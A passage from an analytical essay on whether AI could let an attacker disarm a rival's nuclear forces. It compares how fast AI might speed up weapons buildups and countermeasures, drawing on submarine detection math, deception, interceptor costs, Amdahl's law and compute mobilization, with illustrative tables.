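| None | 12 years | 9 years |
| AI cuts document work to a quarter | 10.5 years | 7.5 years |
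| Waiting also falls to a quarter | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |

The windows are again based on a first sign in year 1 and an attacker's capability that works in year 4. Most of the gain comes from shorter waits, which a ministry can't get just by giving its staff a chatbot. It would have to let reviewers work at the same time instead of one after another, and perhaps remove some of them. Pruet and colleagues compare the present use of AI to the early days of electricity, when factories simply replaced their central source of mechanical power with an electric one. A ministry that uses AI to write the same documents for the same chain of offices is doing something similar, and has not solved the assimilation problem Danzig described.

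AI could also help with technical analysis. Michael suggested using it to build "digital twins", computer models of weapons that let engineers find problems before they build anything. That could shorten some of the six years of physical work as well. Few of the programs GAO reviewed had a digital twin that fully met GAO's recommended practices, so many programs would have to build a good model before AI could help much.

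Fixed budget deadlines make the benefit of AI tools uneven. Suppose the Navy starts writing a requirement in January 2027, must finish it before asking for money, and sends its spending plan to the secretary of defense each summer. If the requirement takes 14 months, the Navy will miss the summer 2027 deadline and have to wait until summer 2028. If AI cuts the work to eight months, the Navy will still miss the 2027 deadline and won't get its money any sooner. If AI cuts it to five months, the Navy will make the deadline and could get its money a year earlier.

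A crash program might benefit more from AI tools than an ordinary one, since saving a year would close the one-year window in the earlier illustration. But a government in a hurry would already have skipped many reviews, leaving less paperwork for AI to speed up.

### Mistakes that look right

Checking becomes the new bottleneck when AI produces more than people can read. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War. An officer would need 100 hours to spend one minute on each of 6,000 solutions. In practice, officers would look at a few and rely on software to discard the rest.

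Errors in AI output are often hard to spot because the text reads well. *AI in Contracting*, a military article published by DVIDS, explains that language models choose words by how often they appear together in the training data, and that the result may be wrong. It advises against replacing experienced professionals with the tools, but some acquisition offices have just lost such people. Training may not fill the gap quickly. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for GenAI.mil courses, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list.

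People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly (automation bias). In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Trust in the AI grew during the third DASH experiment. Henley reports that one officer who began as a skeptic came to regard some of its plans as about "80% solutions" and a good place to start. Using the plans as drafts is sensible, but a tired officer may stop looking for flaws after the tool has been right many times.

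Using AI to write reports to Congress carries a different risk. Some of these reports may be useless, in which case AI reduces wasted work. Others make officials think about a program and give legislators a chance to question it. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". If a legislator's staff then use AI to summarize the report, a program could pass a formal review without anyone having considered whether it makes sense.

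Most of the time saved would remain even after careful checking. If an expert spent 40 hours verifying a report that AI had helped to write in five, the total would be 45 hours instead of 200. Without that check, the Navy could lose years of work on a weapon program if, for example, a decoy's requirement described the wrong kind of sensor and nobody noticed until sea trials.

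## Whether a defender's AI would speed up countermeasures equally

A threatened government could use AI for paperwork and also to design decoys, jammers and quieter submarines, using models like the ones that designed the attacker's sensors. If AI cut every stage of both the buildup and the response to a third of its old length, any window of vulnerability would also shrink to a third. Analysts disagree about whether AI would help both sides equally.

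### The advantage of hiding

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that hiding a few weapons is easier than finding nearly all of them, which is the main reason to expect a defender to keep up. A navy could confuse underwater sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through a loudspeaker. An attacker trying to watch a whole ocean would have to put some sensors in waters the defender patrols, where the defender could tamper with them. A country that expects rivals to record its missile tests could add misleading signals to the tests, so that AI trained on the recordings learns the wrong way to tell warheads from decoys.

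Finding every submarine is also expensive. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that searching an area for a moving submarine never guarantees finding it, because the submarine may slip into water the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding it is:

**1 − e^(−c)**

Here e is about 2.718, and c is how many times over the search has covered the area. One full coverage gives a 63 percent chance of finding the submarine, and reaching 99 percent takes 4.6 coverages. If the submarine then becomes quiet enough to halve the range at which sensors detect it, the same search gives only a 90 percent chance, which makes escape ten times as likely. The formula assumes that the searcher has no clues, so an attacker that could follow a submarine from port would do better.

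False alarms make submarines harder to find. A sonar system may have to classify sounds as submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, an algorithm that mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times reports ten false submarines an hour. Operators can make the algorithm less sensitive, but then it misses faint signals from real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, but Stefanick argues that no algorithm can extract more than a limited amount of information from noisy and deceptive data.

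Stefanick also expects defenses for missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, because sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to their coasts, where the same technology can help them find the American attack submarines hunting there. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, so each loss would now weaken its fleet more.

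In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) similarly concludes that AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, is the only new technology in the debate that improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Forecasts in decades depend on how fast research moves. Stefanick expects submarines to stay reliable for 20 years, but in Pruet and colleagues' thought experiment, undersea science advances ten times as fast, so 20 years of progress would take two. Submarine protection might advance just as quickly, but Stefanick's argument assumes that both sides' sensors and data processing improve in parallel, which would not be true if one side had a large AI lead.

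### Deception

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI could do more to confuse an attacker than to inform one. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that misdirection technologies were beating efforts to see the whole battlefield. In a 2023 book, Geist imagined "fog-of-war machines". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) describes these as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. A defender might use one to surround decoy missile trucks with convincing radio traffic.

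*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains why better sensors might not defeat such tricks. Some of the data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory about which reports to trust, and can't derive it from the reports themselves because they may be part of the deception. The computation can also become unmanageable. If each of 50 sightings could be either a real launcher or a decoy, there are about a quadrillion combinations, and every extra sighting doubles the number.

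A computer rarely has to check every combination. Lin notes that the mathematical results apply to the worst cases, and that approximate answers often take far less computing. But a nearly correct answer may miss one submarine, which would be enough to ruin a disarming strike. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's view that some of these problems may be beyond even very advanced AI, but wasn't sure he would go that far.

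The evidence so far supports the skeptics. Lin quotes the US Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted in 1996 that "in the first quarter of the new century" it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no military can do this.

Lin's most persuasive point is that the defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does. The defender can simulate an attack, try many countermeasures against it and keep the ones that work, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has changed. AI would make those trials easier to run. This advantage is smaller if the defender doesn't know which sensors it has to fool.

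The attacker can also use deception to hide its buildup. Pimpale suggests that a country could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data center in space, in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. A disguise that hid the first sign of a buildup for a year would add a year to the window of vulnerability, unless the defender had time to spare. The side with the better AI might also be better at deception. Pruet and colleagues note that a side whose AI can plan more moves ahead can set traps that its opponent can't foresee.

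### Moves and countermoves

Pimpale uses a contest over missile trucks to show how an AI leader could keep defeating the defender's countermeasures. Radar and camera satellites find trucks in the open, so the defender spends weeks to months covering remote roads with metal mesh and fabric tunnels. The attacker then launches satellites whose lasers can detect engine exhaust seeping through the tunnel walls. The defender responds by sealing the tunnels and cleaning the exhaust, or by switching to electric trucks that draw power from a rail.

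By the end, the defender has built something like the shelters the United States planned for its MX missile and then abandoned. It has also lost much of the benefit of missile trucks, which are cheap and can hide on ordinary roads.

The early moves favor the defender, because it can hang mesh over a road much faster than the attacker can design, build and launch a new kind of satellite. The defender's later moves require heavy construction, where AI helps less. Even then, the attacker has to be confident that its new satellites can see through the latest tunnels, and it can't fully test that before a strike. Pimpale's case is therefore more convincing over ten years than over two.

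### The price of stopping one more missile

Pimpale also argues from the cost-exchange ratio. In his shorter article's example, AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the defender's missile still costs $1 million. That comparison assumes one interceptor per missile, but most orbiting interceptors are on the wrong side of the planet when a missile takes off. Pimpale's longer assessment supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, and stopping ten fired together from one place might take 100,000.

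The table compares that simple example with the defenses in the longer assessment. The ground-based rows assume that each missile carries one warhead and that the attacker fires four interceptors at it. At today's 55 percent accuracy, four interceptors would stop the missile about 96 percent of the time if their failures were independent.

| Attacker's defense | Assumed cost | Cost to stop one more missile |
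|---|---|---|
| Simple example | One interceptor at $100,000 | $0.1 million |
| Ground-based, silos already built | Four interceptors at $3 million each | $12 million |
| Ground-based, new silos | The same, plus a $21 million silo for each | $96 million |
| Space-based, missiles fired together | 10,000 interceptors at $200,000 each, including launch | $2 billion |

If each missile costs $1 million, only the simple example favors the attacker. But the attacker would destroy most of the missiles before launch. If it destroyed 95 percent, the defender would have to build 20 missiles, for $20 million, for one to survive. The $12 million ground-based defense would then be worth buying for the attacker. Putting several small interceptors on each rocket, as Pimpale proposes, would improve the attacker's cost ratio further.

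The $1 million missile, like the $100,000 interceptor, is hypothetical. If real missiles cost $100 million each, 20 of them would cost $2 billion, and even the space-based defense would break even. Sentinel's estimated cost is about $313 million per silo for 450 silos, including command centers and cables. A country with expensive missiles therefore has more to fear from this race than one that can build them cheaply.

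The defender can also choose what to add. Extra warheads on existing missiles are a cheap way to overwhelm ground-based interceptors, but they do little against space-based ones, which would hit a missile before it released its warheads. Missiles fired together from a submarine can exhaust the space-based interceptors within reach, but missiles fired from trucks scattered across a country may not, because each truck launches only one and different interceptors could hit each missile.

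The total cost is even less certain than the ratio. Pimpale puts a constellation of 100,000 interceptors at about $20 billion. Winter-Levy cited talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on American missile defenses that might stop only North Korea's arsenal. The two figures cover different systems and periods, but they are too far apart for either to be a sound basis for planning yet. Pimpale's example also includes no AI savings for the defender. If the defender's AI halved the price of its missiles, the attacker would have to cut its own costs by another half to keep the same ratio.

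### Equal AI, unequal speed

By Amdahl's law, a program gains little from AI if AI can speed up only a small share of the work. The same AI could therefore help one program much more than another. The figures below are illustrative.

| Program | Usual length | Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's buildup | 10 years | 80 percent | 10 times | 2.8 years |
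| Defender's major program | 12 years | 40 percent | 10 times | 7.7 years |
| Defender's simple countermeasure | 3 years | 50 percent | 5 times | 1.8 years |

In this example, the attacker's program becomes more than three and a half times as fast, while the defender's major program becomes less than twice as fast. The attacker gains more because most of its work is design, software and analysis. The defender has to dig silos or weld hulls, which AI can't do.

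Suppose the defender sees the first sign after one year. Without AI, its 12-year program would be ready in year 13, three years after the attacker's capability. With AI on both sides, that gap would grow to almost six years. Without AI, the simple countermeasure would be ready six years before the attacker's capability, so leaders could spend that time doubting the evidence. With AI on both sides, it would be ready in year 2.8, just as the attacker finished, so leaders would have no time to spare.

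Even if AI did its share of the work on the major program instantly, the other 60 percent would still take 7.2 years, which is too long. To finish in time, the defender would have to apply AI to about 94 percent of the work, which is implausible for a submarine.

The example may overstate how much AI would help the attacker. Pimpale himself expects production lines and launch rates, rather than design, to determine when a missile defense is ready. If AI could speed up only half of the attacker's work, the buildup would take five and a half years. The simple countermeasure would then be ready almost three years before the buildup was complete, though the major program would still be ready more than three years after it.

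AI quality matters most to the side that can use AI for most of its work. If the attacker's AI were half as fast, its buildup would take 3.6 years instead of 2.8, almost ten months longer. Halving the speed of the defender's AI would delay the simple countermeasure by less than four months. A defender with second-rate AI could therefore still build decoys reasonably quickly, but the delay would matter if it had no time to spare.

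### Who would have the AI

China and Russia, which might both have to respond to a disarming threat, are in very different positions. Pimpale thinks China could overturn the seven-month American lead in AI, particularly if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because China has more industrial capacity to build chips and power data centers. He also thinks AI companies stay close in capability largely because their secrets leak. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a new method of training models to reason, and its American and Chinese rivals were soon using it. If governments began to guard such methods like weapons designs, the gap could grow.

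Computing power may matter more than secrets. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an American rule, effective November 19, that requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such chips abroad without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

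Such a delay would matter more in a contest to design new sensors than in one to build decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its arsenal gives it to strengthen that arsenal. The essay is much more pessimistic about Russia, arguing that Russia cannot compete in AI at all and might eventually decline without losing a war.

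Russia could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pimpale expects it to rely on models several years behind the best, because using another country's AI in its military would be a security risk. The lag may be shorter, since the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading public models. But those open-weight models are Chinese, and the Russian military would have to check them for hidden flaws and find enough chips to run them. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate the lag.

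A country may own computing power without being able to use it in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that power is available. They also propose National Inference Compute, which would track how much useful AI output a country can sustain at a given quality, but they give no figures for any country.

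Suppose one country has ten times as much computing power as its rival but takes a year to move it to secret work, while the rival takes a month. For about the first 13 months, the rival would have done more secret computing in total. The first country would then pull ahead, and by the end of an 18-month emergency it would have done about three and a half times as much. Mobilization time therefore matters most in a short crisis, and a government can reduce it in advance by clearing staff and preparing secure data centers.

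Pimpale suggests that the leading side could agree by treaty to place older missile designs or AI models in escrow and forfeit them to the weaker side if it broke the agreement. That would limit how far the weaker side could fall behind, but a government that believed it was about to win would have little reason to agree.

### When both sides invest more

AI could also change the balance between attack and defense by letting both sides do more of everything. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019).

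Suppose a command network's software has ten flaws, and a cyberattacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
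| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

These numbers are illustrative. When both sides search only a little, the attacker often finds a flaw the defender missed, but when both search almost completely, the defender has usually fixed whatever the attacker finds. Better AI for everyone could therefore make nuclear command networks less safe for a time and then safer than before.

The later benefit depends on the defender installing its fixes. A military may take months to test a change to a system that can launch nuclear weapons, and an attacker can still use the flaw during that time. The defender also needs AI about as good as the attacker's. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender finds half, the attacker will almost certainly have one it can use.

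Heavy investment by both sides may favor the attacker in submarine hunting. In the ground invasion model, it favors the defender because a large enough army can guard the whole border. In the ocean, the attacker is the one trying to cover everything. If both sides kept spending, the ocean might eventually hold so many sensors that making a submarine even quieter would no longer protect it. Stefanick's and Sanchez's findings suggest that point is distant, but the general model does not rule it out.

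### Countermeasures that could keep pace

A countermeasure is most likely to keep up with a buildup if the defender already has the materials, doesn't need the best AI and can improve the countermeasure in small steps. The last column below is a judgment about a buildup that takes around three years.

| Countermeasure | What sets its speed | Need for leading AI | Chance of keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
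| Mesh, fabric tunnels and decoy trucks | Ordinary construction | Low | Good |
| Extra warheads already in storage | Trained crews and suitable missiles | Low | Good |
| Jammers and false submarine sounds | Knowing the sensor, then sea trials | Moderate | Fair |
| Fixes to command networks | Testing and installation | High | Uncertain |
| Large networks of sealed tunnels | Heavy construction | Low | Poor |
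| New submarines | Shipyards and skilled workers | Low | Very poor |

Several of these can be in place before anyone knows exactly what the attacker is building. In earlier examples Lin gives of the same kind of response, missile designers answered missile defenses with multiple warheads and decoys, and air forces answered radar with jamming, low flying and clouds of reflective strips.

Nuclear weapons are old technology. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first ones contained no computers, and that even long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. A country without leading AI could therefore still build more nuclear weapons, or look for ways to deliver them without missiles. Winter-Levy mentioned underwater drones and bombs smuggled into a rival's territory in advance.

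Goldstein and Salib also describe a desperate option: a weak state could hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own land and threaten to set it off. If the explosions damaged the climate badly enough, no missile defense could protect the attacker. Pimpale doubts that fallout alone would destroy a distant country. The state would also kill many of its own people first, so its leaders would have trouble convincing anyone that they would carry out the threat.

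Decoys and jammers have to fool the sensors the attacker uses. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, the American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines began to shrink only in the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring had told the Soviet Union how easily its submarines could be heard and Soviet engineers had obtained technology to quiet them. AI might have helped those engineers design quieter machinery years sooner, but only once they knew noise was giving their submarines away.
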